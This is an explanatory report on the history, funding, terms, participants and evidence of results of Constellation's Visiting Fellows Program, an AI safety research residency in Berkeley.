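# Constellation's Visiting Fellows Program in Berkeley: founding and design

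## Constellation and its first call for visiting researchers

Constellation is a research center in Berkeley, California, where people from many organizations work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. It began as a shared office. In the winter of 2023–24, it opened that office to visiting researchers, who would bring their own projects and stay for a couple of months. Constellation called this the Visiting Researcher Program. It later renamed the program Visiting Fellows and now offers stays of three to six months.

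Most public information about the program comes from Constellation's own announcements and job advertisements. Constellation itself is easier to check, because there are grant records, tax filings and a public argument from 2023 about how close it was to its main funder.

### From Redwood's office to a separate nonprofit

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that started technical work on AI safety in 2021, created Constellation so that like-minded organizations could share knowledge and work together. Staff from two other research nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy often worked there in the early days. The office covered about 30,000 square feet, and Redwood advertised for an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef to run it. Redwood described Constellation in its tax filing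 for 2022, excerpted by Intellispect, as a co-working space "for similarly motivated organizations and individuals".

By June 2023 people from roughly 20 organizations used the space, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page *Constellation*. On that page, Open Philanthropy also called Constellation "a project of Redwood Research". In April 2024 it described Constellation as "an independent research center". Constellation therefore became independent at some point in those ten months, and tax records narrow the period a little.

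Constellation formed and began operations in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile based on the nonprofit's first tax filing. It had 13 employees that year. Redwood transferred $4,341,360 to Constellation, consisting of a grant Redwood had held for Constellation's use and other assets that belonged with the office.

Salaries suggest a more precise date. Nate Thomas, who cofounded Redwood and then moved to lead Constellation, earned $183,333 from Redwood in 2023 and $91,091 from a related organization, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists the same $91,091 as his pay from Constellation. Together the two sums make about one year's salary, with eight months from Redwood and four from Constellation, which would put his move near the start of September 2023. The same calculation suggests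 that James Bregan, who had run Constellation's operations inside Redwood, moved around the start of August. Both estimates assume that each of them left Redwood's payroll on joining Constellation's, and the dates would shift if they worked for both for a time.

The legal work took longer. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* dates the ruling on Constellation's tax exemption to January 2024, when the first visitors were due. Redwood was still transferring assets to Constellation after that. Its 2024 filing, as Siviq reproduces it, includes a further $250,000 grant and $429,955 of improvements to the leased office, both "deemed to belong to new Constellation entity".

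Constellation was independent of Redwood in that it had its own accounts and tax status, but some of the same people ran both nonprofits. In 2024 Thomas still chaired Redwood's board and Bregan was its secretary and treasurer, both without pay, while both drew full salaries at Constellation. The two nonprofits shared a street address, suite and telephone number, and Cause IQ still lists Constellation as a subordinate of Redwood.

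The nonprofit is now called Constellation Institute (its tax number is the same), and the research center is one of its projects. Constellation lists Nicole Ross as its interim chief executive. In a job advertisement on Built In SF, Constellation says that over 200 people from dozens of organizations come through the office each week.

### Open Philanthropy's money and the objection to it

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced three awards to Constellation in about a year. The first, in June 2023, was $3 million for the office. The second, in April 2024, was $3.2 million in general support, not tied to a particular activity. The third, recommended in June 2024, consisted of two grants totaling $16.75 million for Constellation's activities and related operating costs. The activities included research, workshops on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue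 the goals people intend), and "field-building activities such as residencies and fellowship programs".

That phrase is the closest the grant descriptions come to mentioning the visiting program. Nobody has published a figure for what the program costs, in total or per visitor. The awards don't help in estimating one because their $22.95 million total covers the whole institution, including rent, kitchen, staff, workshops and several programs. The awards are also hard to assign to particular years. Lucido Data puts Constellation's 2024 revenue at $12.6 million, well below the $19.95 million awarded that year, so Constellation cannot have booked all of it in 2024.

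The first visiting round was to end on 1 March 2024, before either of that year's awards, so neither could have funded it. The money most likely came from what Constellation already held, and a good part of that probably came from Open Philanthropy too. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and by Thomas's own account about a third of it went to running Constellation.

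This closeness had already drawn criticism. At the end of March 2023, seven months before the first call, a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on an online forum. They wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff worked from Constellation and that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, sat on Redwood's three-person board. The critics also described personal relationships, including a marriage, between people who led or governed Redwood and people who made grants at Open Philanthropy. They thought inadequate checks on these conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization had received so much money. They also worried that a grantee has less reason to write up its work for others to judge when its funder works in the same building and already knows its plans.

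Thomas, who then led Redwood, replied in public and conceded a good deal, above all that Redwood had tried to grow too quickly. A reader pointed out that the reply did not address the conflicts of interest. Thomas did say, though, that Karnofsky had warned against the rapid growth several times, as had Ajeya Cotra, another member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Redwood went ahead anyway, which Thomas now thought was a mistake. A more distant funder would probably not have seen enough to give the warning, but it might have found it easier to withhold the next grant.

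Another reader defended the board seat as normal and responsible practice for a funder. A board seat does seem a reasonable answer to worries about oversight, but it doesn't stop grantmakers from assessing people they have personal ties to. According to ProPublica's records, Karnofsky left Redwood's board in November 2023 and Cotra served until August 2024, so someone from Open Philanthropy was on that board when each of the three awards was made. By the time of the two 2024 awards, the recipient was legally a different nonprofit.

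The critics also complained about the office itself, and this complaint may matter more to a prospective visitor. About ten people, five of them Constellation members, had told them of pressure to defer or conform there, for example in lunch conversations. The critics later described it as a feeling that one had to behave as funders and senior leaders seemed to want. One reader objected that every workplace has some pressure like this and that nobody could judge the claim as written. The critics agreed that it was hard to judge and kept the claim, adding some detail.

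Bill Zito, who helped run Constellation, answered that the culture there should be welcoming and comfortable for members and visitors. Zito asked for feedback and put off a fuller reply until the critics published their planned piece on Constellation. A researcher at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had used the office while getting started, wrote that as a woman she felt very comfortable there and had never felt she had to defer. She added that her experience was not strong evidence about other people's. All of this amounts to a handful of impressions, most of them secondhand, of the office that Constellation was about to open to newcomers.

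### The call of October 2023

*Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) announced the program on 26 October 2023. AF and billz are forum handles; the other two signatories were Alexandra Bates and Thomas. The announcement described Constellation as a research center "dedicated to safely navigating the development of transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It mentioned Redwood only in passing, as the organizer of an earlier research program and as one of the places where past participants now worked.

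Constellation planned to host around 20 researchers at its Berkeley office from 8 January to 1 March 2024, with flexible start and end dates, and to cover their housing and travel. Visitors would meet prominent people in the field, discuss ideas with them and look for collaborators "while continuing their research from our offices". The organizers wrote that their wider purpose was to grow and support the "ecosystem" of people who work on AI safety.

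Twenty was a modest start. In a later job advertisement, which Sonara reposted, Constellation counted over 100 researchers hosted through the program during 2024.

*Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* gives the deadline as 17 November in the copy that carries the publication date, and as 10 November in the copy on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The most likely explanation is that the organizers extended the deadline by a week and corrected only one copy, although neither copy mentions an extension. Applicants had either 15 or 22 days to apply, and those who got in had less than two months, including the holidays, between the deadline and the first day in Berkeley. People with fixed teaching schedules or a notice period to serve would have found that hard, and the flexible dates may have been meant for them.

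The organizers encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure about their fit, and especially encouraged women and underrepresented minorities. They may have added this second encouragement partly in response to the critics who had faulted Redwood in March for its lack of diversity, but similar calls often include it.

Constellation cited its experience helping to run two training programs. The ML for Alignment Bootcamp taught machine learning to people moving into alignment work, and REMIX was Redwood's month-long research program on the internals of AI models. Constellation wrote that over 15 former participants now worked on AI safety at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It did not give the total number of participants, so a success rate cannot be calculated. This experience was also in teaching, mostly people early in their careers, while the Visiting Researcher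 Program had no course.

### What the Astra Fellowship offered instead

The same post announced a second program, the Astra Fellowship. Both programs were to take around 20 people, start on 8 January and use the same office, and both covered housing and travel.

| | Visiting Researcher Program | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dates in 2024 | 8 January to 1 March | 8 January to 1 April |
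| Research | The visitor's own, already under way | Done with an experienced advisor |
| Stipend | None mentioned | Yes, on top of housing and travel |

Readers who commented on the post asked about Astra, and nearly all their questions were mainly about the advisors. One asked how to choose between Astra and MATS, a larger mentoring program for new AI safety researchers that ran at about the same time. Bates answered that the main differences were the advisors and the location, since Astra fellows could talk to the researchers who regularly worked from Constellation. Ryan Kidd, making the case for MATS, stressed its support staff, alumni network and cohort of 50 to 60. Kidd also called Astra the obviously better choice for some applicants, including those mainly interested in AI governance, where MATS had no mentors that winter. Four researchers were mentoring in both programs. Only Astra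 had advisors from Open Philanthropy, including Cotra, so Constellation could now offer fellows advice from the funder's staff.

The complaint on LessWrong was that the list of advisors was too narrow. One reader thought that most of them worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), tested models for dangerous behavior, or had views on the alignment problem similar to Paul Christiano's. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and had been on Redwood's board until that June. Nobody on the list worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The organizers replied that they might add a few advisors and that some had chosen not to appear on the website. The reader who pointed out the gap acknowledged that very few people worked in the missing areas and that they might not be free to advise.

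This was a serious matter for Astra fellows, whose advisors largely determined what they could work on, but it mattered much less to visiting researchers. A visitor with a project in agent foundations could continue it in Berkeley even if nobody there shared the approach, although finding a collaborator might have been harder.

The terms of the call effectively required prior research, though the call never listed it as a condition. Visitors would have no advisor to give them a question, and eight weeks is very little time to start a project from nothing. The post also mentioned no money for living costs beyond housing and travel. The program therefore suited people who already had research in progress, a salary or grant to live on, and enough independence to leave home for two months. People who still needed a project and supervision were a better fit for Astra.

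In *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, the notice for a later round, Constellation's staff presented the program as a chance to work from the office, "as opposed to a mentorship program or a job", and wrote that an ideal candidate would already have funding. The stated aims barely changed from the first call. On a later program page, Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, visitors still come to meet leading researchers, exchange ideas and find collaborators. But the first call invited researchers, while this page invites "professionals" to continue their "work" in Berkeley, which could include people who do no research.

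## Who can come, how they are chosen and what they receive

The first round, in winter 2024, lasted eight working weeks. Under the 2026 terms, set out in Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, people who already work full-time on AI safety can spend three to six months in Berkeley. Constellation pays for their housing, travel and weekday meals but gives them no stipend. The basic offer has otherwise changed little, although Constellation broadened its description of who should apply in 2025 and has since narrowed it again.

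| | Winter 2024 | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Visiting Researcher Program | Visiting Fellows | Visiting Fellowship |
| Length of stay | 8 January to 1 March, with flexible dates | Three to six months | Three to six months |
| People invited | Researchers | Researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs and other professionals | AI safety researchers |
| Costs covered | Housing and travel | Housing, travel and weekday meals | Housing, travel and weekday meals |
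| Stipend | None offered | None offered | None offered |

The first program and the later one are probably the same, but this is an inference, because Constellation does not seem to have announced the change of name. *Visiting Fellows*, Constellation's page for the fall 2025 round, repeats the aims from the first call almost word for word. The office and the basic offer were also the same.

Constellation introduced the longer stay soon after the first round. Its job advertisement *Program Manager* described fellows who had spent three months or more at the center in 2024.

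### Time in Berkeley

Constellation says it admits a new cohort every quarter, and the dates of two successive rounds are consistent with this. The fall 2025 cohort had a deadline of 13 June and a September start. *Visiting Fellow*, a listing for the effective altruism movement, gives the next deadline as 6 October and the season as December to February. Fellows can stay for six months, so cohorts can overlap.

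The fall 2025 program started at least eleven weeks after the application deadline. The winter round allowed about eight weeks, roughly the same as the first call. That is short notice for anyone who has to arrange leave and move for up to half a year. After closing applications for fall 2026, Constellation gave no date for the next round and asked interested people to fill in a form to be notified.

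The program has no remote places. Constellation expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average because, it says, working with people in person is one of the program's main benefits. Fellows set their own hours. The winter 2025–26 round had the same minimum, according to another listing titled *Visiting Fellow*, which is an AI-generated summary of the terms. People who couldn't come to Berkeley could express interest in attending a workshop instead.

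A fellow who takes the shortest stay, three months, and attends the minimum number of days spends about 39 days in the office. A first-round visitor who came in every weekday would have had 40. The longer program therefore doesn't necessarily mean more days at Constellation, but it gives fellows more time to turn a first-week conversation into a joint project and leaves two weekdays a week for other commitments.

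Constellation prefers fellows to stay for their full three to six months, but it will accept a late start or an early departure if they are there for most of the program. In its first call, it described the dates as flexible. That was perhaps easier to offer when the whole round lasted less than two months.

Fellows may take part for up to six months within any two-year period. Someone who stays for three months could come back for another three fairly soon, but someone who uses all six at once would have to wait about a year and a half if Constellation applies the rule strictly. The limit keeps places open for new people and prevents fellows from using the program as a permanent base. Constellation's *Programs* describes a separate arrangement that gives established individuals and organizations ongoing access to the office.

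### Who should apply

Applicants should work full-time on one of Constellation's focus areas or something closely related. In May 2025 these areas included AI safety, governance, forecasting and moral patienthood (the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake). Someone who works full-time in another field and on AI safety only as a side project would not seem to qualify, but Constellation encourages people who are unsure about their fit to apply.

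The invitation was broadest that month, when Constellation offered stays to "researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs, and other professionals" in a notice that the University of Southern California's computer science department passed on to its doctoral students (USC Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science, 2025). The first call had invited only researchers. By 2026 Constellation was again describing the program as for AI safety researchers. *Opportunities Board*, in an AI-generated entry on the fall 2026 round, lists it as open to researchers from academia, industry and government.

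This may be less of a return to the original audience than it seems. In the 2026 terms, Constellation also says that anyone "working full-time on AI safety" should apply, which an engineer or a policy adviser could fairly take as an invitation. It still lists nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments as places that fellows come from, and not everyone who works on AI safety in a government or a think tank would call themselves a researcher.

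Constellation now has other programs for some of the people it invited in 2025. Its incubator gives founders of new organizations four months of funding and practical help. Experienced professionals from other industries who want to contribute to the field can make short visits. A three-month program serves generalists, people who organize, manage and build things for the field. An entrepreneur who might have applied to Visiting Fellows in 2025 would probably do better with the incubator in 2026, because it provides funding. That would be a sensible reason for changing the wording, though Constellation has not said it was the reason.

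Constellation welcomes international applicants and, since the first call for applications, has especially encouraged women and people from underrepresented minorities to apply. It has not published figures on who applies or gets in, so outsiders cannot tell whether the encouragement has had any effect.

### How Constellation chooses fellows

Most of Constellation's public information about selection comes from its notice for the fall 2025 round, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*. Its staff estimated that the application form would take 20 to 45 minutes. They wanted people who "haven't spent much time in our office before" and aimed to make visits easier for people from outside the San Francisco Bay Area. An ideal candidate would have funding and either a mentor for the project or enough experience to do mostly self-directed work.

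The option of having a mentor matters for younger applicants. A doctoral student whose supervisor stays in touch from another city could meet the description as well as a senior researcher. A recent graduate with a good idea but no supervisor or grant would meet neither part of it.

The 2026 terms do not include the preference for newcomers. It would fit poorly with the rule on repeat visits, because anyone returning for a second three months has already spent a good deal of time in the office. Constellation may have dropped the preference, or may still apply it when it has more good candidates than places.

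Constellation has not published an acceptance rate, the number of applications or a scoring method for any round. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to ways into the field, repeats an estimate that selective full-time programs accept around 3 to 10 percent of applicants. For the fellows program at Anthropic, an AI company, the rate is near 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applications. These rates are a poor guide to Constellation's, because those programs pay or train people and many are open to people who are new to AI safety. Far fewer people already work full-time on the subject and can afford several months without a stipend, so Constellation may accept a larger share of its applicants, though that is a guess.

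Constellation's job advertisements for the staff who run the program give some idea of how it recruits and selects fellows. *Program Manager* made the new employee responsible for designing the selection process, defining its criteria and meeting the program's recruiting goals, including through "customized direct outreach". *Program Manager, Hosting* called for someone who could judge the technical depth and quality of a candidate's research. That person would find candidates through community networks and relationships with key organizations, and handle incoming applications and requests.

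Constellation takes people into its programs through open calls, but its staff also approach people they would like to have, and anyone can refer a possible fellow by emailing a sentence or two on why that person would fit. The number of places that go to people the staff already had in mind is not public, so a strong applicant they don't know might be competing for nearly all of the places or only a few.

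The staff probably also consider what an applicant would add to the office, since Constellation made its program managers responsible for participants' impact on the rest of its network as well as for their own experience. Two equally good researchers might have different chances if one worked on a subject already well represented in the building. Some discretion is hard to avoid when the candidates may include machine learning researchers, lawyers and forecasters, because no single score would suit them all. But the same small organization finds candidates, sets the criteria and chooses among them, and unsuccessful applicants have no published standard to compare the decision with.

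### Housing, meals and the office

Constellation covers housing in Berkeley and travel to and from the program. In the fall 2025 terms, it said it would reimburse travel and either provide housing or pay for it. Reimbursement normally means that the fellow buys the ticket and gets the money back later, which could be a nuisance for someone flying in from another continent on a small income. In the 2026 terms, Constellation says only that it covers the cost.

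Fellows can use the office at any hour and get lunch and dinner there every weekday. The first call did not mention meals for visitors, but the office already had a staffed kitchen, so the first visitors may well have eaten there too.

The meals are also meant to bring people together. In the 2025 recruiting notice, Constellation's staff described how someone might mention a project over lunch and get a good idea or an offer of help. The critics of March 2023 had reported that some people felt pressure to defer to others in lunch conversations there, though the two accounts could easily both be true.

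Nothing on the program is compulsory. Constellation calls the fellowship "lightly-structured" and offers regular talks and help in meeting people in the fellow's field. According to the job advertisements, program managers also identify useful one-to-one meetings and arrange talks and workshops to suit participants' needs. Personal introductions may be the most valuable part for someone who knows nobody in Berkeley, since over 100 researchers work on the focus areas there and a newcomer would not know whom to approach. The desk and the free housing probably matter more to someone who already has collaborators in the building.

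Constellation gives international applicants guidance on the visa process. It does not promise to sponsor visas for fellows, although its job advertisements promise this to employees. A researcher who needs a visa would benefit from finding out early what the guidance includes, especially because the program starts only eight to eleven weeks after the deadline.

The 2026 terms do not mention health insurance, computing costs, or housing for a partner or children. Constellation may deal with some of these case by case. A person with a family would still have to ask before applying, because a room meant for one visitor may not suit them.

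### Five months without a stipend

Visiting fellows receive no stipend, unlike participants in the Astra Fellowship, Constellation's five-month program for people who work with a mentor. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a monthly stipend of $8,400, and cleverhack's guide still had the same figure in November 2026. An Astra fellow who completes the program receives $42,000.

That difference may not matter to a researcher with a salary. If a university or company keeps paying an employee $8,400 a month during a five-month visit to Constellation, the employee also ends up with $42,000, along with free housing in Berkeley and ten free meals a week. The visit might even save the employee money, unless they have to keep paying rent at home. However, the employer has to agree to the absence.

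Constellation would cover an unfunded researcher's largest living costs in Berkeley, but the researcher would earn nothing for five months and would still have to pay for other food, insurance, debts and any rent at home. Some people could manage on savings, but many could not, including some of the independent researchers who have the most to gain from an office full of colleagues.

The full $42,000 somewhat overstates the difference. Constellation covered housing for Astra fellows in the first round but does not now list it among Astra's benefits. If Astra fellows now pay their own rent, while visiting fellows get free housing, the gap is smaller. At an assumed rent of $2,000 a month, it would fall to $32,000.

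Computing costs could widen the gap again. Astra provides around $15,000 a month for each fellow doing empirical research, or about $75,000 over five months. The terms for visiting fellows include no such budget. This would matter little to fellows who write about policy or do theoretical work, but those who train or test large models would have to get computing through an employer or a grant. For them, the lack of a computing budget could be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a stipend.

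Constellation left a second block of "Program details" on the older Visiting Fellows page, below the real terms. This block comes from the first Astra round and does not apply to visiting fellows. It lists $15,000 grants for ten weeks of research, advisors for the fellows, a second round of applications and final decisions by 1 December 2023. The grants came from an Australian charity, AI Safety Support, which offered them to people accepted by Astra.

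### The paid residency

Constellation asks applicants to say in the application if funding is a barrier, and says it "may arrange a paid residency or help you find funding". It does not say how often it has done either. The October 2025 listing also included help with finding funding, so that part of the offer is at least a year old.

An applicant might hesitate to ask for financial help because Constellation's staff wrote in 2025 that an ideal candidate would already have funding. Constellation has not said whether it chooses fellows before it looks at their finances. If it does, it could remove the worry by saying so.

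It is also unclear what the paid residency is now. Constellation used to run the Constellation Residency, a year-long salaried position for self-directed work, and listed it beside Visiting Fellows. In an undated job advertisement for research program managers, and in one version of an advertisement for a recruiter, Constellation wrote that it supported individual researchers through the Residency and cohorts of independent researchers as Visiting Fellows. In the version of the recruiter advertisement that Constellation (2026) posted on 30 January, the sentence is the same except that it omits the Residency.

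That sentence in the advertisement could be wrong about the Residency. It is out of date about Astra, which it says Constellation ran "previously", even though a new Astra cohort had started work on 5 January.

The program list suggests the same thing, though. In November 2026 it did not include the Constellation Residency, and the Residency's old web address now leads to that list, *Programs*. The only residency listed is the Generator Residency, which is for generalists. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Constellation runs it with another organization, Kairos, and its first residents worked on projects such as workshops and a talent directory. The program would not suit most researchers who wanted to continue their own studies.

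The Constellation Residency has therefore most likely closed to applicants, perhaps by the end of January 2026. Constellation might still arrange a salaried place for an individual, and the words "paid residency" in the 2026 terms may refer to that. They may also be left over from when the Residency was open, like the Astra text on the older page. Anyone whose visit depends on being paid should ask Constellation whether it still offers salaried places before applying.

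MATS, the mentoring program that competed with Astra for applicants in 2023, now has a similar position, a residency for researchers with their own long-term projects. According to cleverhack, it lasts six to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually. Residents must spend at least a third of their time at a MATS office, and one of those offices is in Berkeley.

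## Who has come and what is known of the results

Constellation says its Visiting Fellows program brought over 100 researchers to Berkeley in 2024. On its website, two former fellows say the program helped them, and one credits it with his move to Berkeley and his job there. No survey of fellows or outside evaluation seems to be public, so it is hard to tell whether their experience was typical.

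### Over 100 researchers in 2024

Constellation wrote in an undated job advertisement that the program had brought "over 100+ researchers from around the world" into its network for three months or more in 2024. It does not seem to have published a list of names, or a headcount for 2025 or 2026.

This count is about five times the 20 or so places in the first call, and may or may not include that first round. Anyone who kept to the first round's planned dates stayed for less than eight weeks, though some visitors may have stayed into the spring. Constellation may also have counted everyone who came in 2024 and described the length of their stays imprecisely.

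The program probably grew less than the comparison suggests. If 100 people each stayed three months, spread evenly over the year, about 25 would have been in Berkeley at any one time, or about 30 if all 100 came after the first round ended. A typical group may therefore have been only slightly larger than the first, with most of the growth coming from running the program all year. If most fellows stayed six months, however, closer to 50 would have been there at once.

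Constellation said in the same advertisement that over 100 people were in its office in a typical week. Fellows may well have made up at least a quarter of them.

### Five fellows from 2024

Constellation profiles five of the 2024 fellows on its older program page. It lists the positions they held when it wrote the profiles, which sometimes differed from those they held during their stay.

| Fellow | Position | Work during the stay |
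|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director of Epoch AI | Not stated |
| Sarah Schwettmann | Research scientist at MIT and co-founder of Transluce | Not stated |
| Alex Mallen | Researcher at Redwood Research | Getting AI systems to reveal what they know when human oversight is limited |
| Aishwarya Saxena | Co-founder of the Vista Institute for AI Policy | Liability and insurance as ways to make AI developers act responsibly |
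| Alan Chan | Research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and doctoral student at Mila, in Quebec | Infrastructure for the reliable use of AI agents |

Epoch AI studies trends in machine learning, and Transluce builds tools for understanding AI systems. Schwettmann researches how to automate interpretability. Saxena is a lawyer whose earlier expertise included nuclear and energy law. Mallen was still at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, during his fellowship and joined Redwood afterward.

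All five had a profession or a research program of their own, as the fellowship's terms would suggest. But they make up less than a twentieth of the year's fellows, and Constellation picked them to advertise the program, so a typical fellow may have been less established.

### Papers from the stays

One paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), names the program in its acknowledgments. It uses knowledge of a model's inner workings to prove how well the model performs. The paper thanks Constellation and FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley, for hosting some of its authors, "including as part of the Visiting Fellows Program and Astra Fellowship". It does not say who held which fellowship or what the fellows did in Berkeley. It also credits the Alignment Research Center with making the project possible, and a training program in Cambridge, England,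 with bringing some of the authors together. Constellation seems to have given them a good place to work on a project that others had started and paid for.

Mallen and Chan each published a paper that closely matches Constellation's description of their stay. Neither paper mentions Constellation in its acknowledgments, so the papers' subject and timing are the only evidence linking them to the stays.

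In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on labels that teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experts can label examples accurately but are expensive, while cheap labels are often wrong. The comparisons mostly assumed that a good label costs ten times as much as a cheap one. Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget covered 64 good labels or fewer, and buying only good ones worked best when it covered about 1,000. Between those budgets, many cheap labels followed by some good ones gave better results than either kind alone. Adding a few worked examples to the model's instructions raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at no extra labeling cost. The experiments covered only questions with two possible answers, and Mallen and Belrose wrote that it was unclear how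 closely these resemble problems that are difficult for human experts.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues argue that good training will not be enough to make AI agents safe and useful, much as driving lessons do not remove the need for traffic lights. An agent here is an AI system that can act in the world, for example by buying goods online. The paper reports no experiments but proposes shared systems for tracing an agent's actions to a person or company, governing how agents deal with each other and with online services, and detecting and undoing harm. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed standard could be very hard to replace once everyone depends on it, as has happened with the protocol that routes internet traffic.

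It is hard to say what the fellowship added to either paper, because Mallen and Chan might have produced much the same work without it. Mallen was doing EleutherAI's work while in Berkeley. Chan had been publishing on the risks of AI agents since at least 2023, and he wrote the paper with seven co-authors from his own institute and several universities.

In their acknowledgments, Mallen and Belrose thank Buck Shlegeris for comments on early stages of the work, and they frame the problem in a way he had set out a few months before. Shlegeris works at Redwood, which later hired Mallen. This is one hint of what the office may have contributed, since the program is meant to produce this kind of contact, though they could easily have exchanged drafts by email.

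Constellation claims more for its network as a whole, saying that some papers "only exist because their authors met at Constellation". It features four publications beside the claim, including one on how language models can pass on traits through hidden signals in training data. It does not say which of the four, if any, began with such a meeting, or whether visiting fellows worked on them.

### What former fellows say

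Mallen makes the most specific claim for the program. In a testimonial that Constellation published, he says that without Visiting Fellows he probably would not have moved to Berkeley for the long term or got a job at Redwood, "at least not within the year following Visiting Fellows".

This is more useful than ordinary praise because Mallen says what he thinks would have happened without the program. He is well placed to judge his own plans, though he can't be sure what he would have done. His wording suggests he may have made the same move a year or two later. In that case the program brought the move forward, which might still matter a lot in a field that changes as fast as AI.

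The benefit to AI safety is less certain than the benefit to Mallen. He was already doing relevant research at EleutherAI, so he moved from one nonprofit to another. The field gains if his work at Redwood is more valuable or if he learns faster there, but he doesn't discuss either in his testimonial. It is also unsurprising that a fellow found a job at Redwood, given how close it is to Constellation. A fellow whose interests were further from Redwood's might have had fewer openings nearby.

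Erik Jenner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls the fellowship "tremendously helpful for refining my views on AI safety" and for becoming a better researcher. He adds that he learned about many ideas at Constellation that later became highly influential, both in his own work and more widely. This fits one of the aims in the program's 2026 terms, to help fellows "make intellectual progress on AI safety". In the published extract, Jenner does not say which views changed or which ideas he means, so readers cannot trace the effect on his research.

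Jenner may already have been in Berkeley when he became a visiting fellow. According to MATS's short biography, *Erik Jenner*, he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, before he joined Google DeepMind in February 2025. Constellation does not date his fellowship, but if he held it as a student, he was already in a research center there devoted to safe AI. His praise would then suggest that the office is useful even to people who already have AI safety colleagues nearby. It would be weaker evidence of the program's value to the researchers from elsewhere whom Constellation's staff later said they wanted to reach.

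Other endorsements on Constellation's website are not good evidence about the fellowship. Sevilla, who was a visiting fellow, praises Constellation as a stimulating place with rich discussions at every lunch, but does not mention the program. Gabe Wu, now at OpenAI, says he learned more about a topic in four weeks than ever before, which sounds more like one of the month-long training programs than a fellowship of three months or more.

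Constellation chose all of these quotations, so they are unlikely to include one from a fellow who got little out of the stay. Because the program took over 100 people in one year, two testimonials about the fellowship show that it can help someone a great deal, but not how often it does.

Independently published accounts might correct for this, but no first-person account by a visiting fellow has turned up outside Constellation's own pages. Some may exist on personal blogs or in forum comments. The 2023 complaints about pressure to defer to senior people in the office predate the first visitors, and no fellow seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed them since.

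### Why Astra's job figure does not carry over

Constellation does report that over 80 percent of the Astra Fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. A 2026 forum notice, *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, has a slightly different version, in which 80 percent "landed" full-time safety jobs after the program.

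The figure does not apply to Visiting Fellows, mainly because the two programs admit different people. Astra is for people who want to move into a full-time AI safety job or start an organization, and it does not require experience in the field. Visiting fellows are supposed to be doing such work already, so they would score close to 100 percent on Astra's measure on the day they arrived.

Astra also does much more to help people find work than the Visiting Fellows Program, which gives fellows a desk and introductions and leaves them to make use of these themselves. Astra fellows have mentors, research managers and a placement service, and Constellation expects many of them to join organizations that take part in Astra.

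Constellation says that 75 people took part in its machine learning bootcamp and that over 20 percent of the graduates went on to full-time roles at companies such as Anthropic and Redwood. Astra's rate was over 80 percent, but the bootcamp lasted only a month, so its lower rate is not necessarily a worse result. Because the two rates differ so much, there is no good reason to assume that the Visiting Fellows Program would match either.

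In the recruiting notice of May 2025, Constellation's staff made the broader claim that "dozens of participants in past Constellation programs" had gone on to safety-focused roles. This has a similar problem, because it could be true even if no visiting fellow had ever changed jobs. The bootcamp's rate implies that at least 15 of its participants took such roles. Constellation has also said that Astra paired over 30 early-career researchers with mentors, and if they were the first cohort, Astra's rate adds about 25 more, for a total of around 40.

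Some people have also been through both programs. Romeo Dean spent six months as an Astra fellow making forecasts about AI, then continued the work at Constellation as a visiting fellow, according to *Romeo Dean*, a biography from IAPS, an AI policy think tank he was about to join. Dean later co-founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. In a joint testimonial, he and his co-founder Eli Lifland credit Astra with an important part in this but do not mention the visiting fellowship. The fellowship may have given Dean time to develop the work he began at Astra, but a job-placement figure would not show how much each program contributed.

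### What a follow-up would need to ask

Constellation reports no results for the visiting program in its 2026 terms, and no survey of former fellows, follow-up study or outside evaluation has been found. A useful evaluation would have to measure something other than employment. Evaluators could ask fellows, a year or two after they left, which collaborations had started in Berkeley, whether they had changed what they worked on, and what they thought they would have done without the stay. Mallen's testimonial is in effect one answer to the last question. Answers from a whole cohort, including those who were disappointed, would be far more informative, especially if compared with the later work of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

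Constellation may already have some of this information, since its advertisement for program managers lists helping to "design and measure program goals" among their duties.
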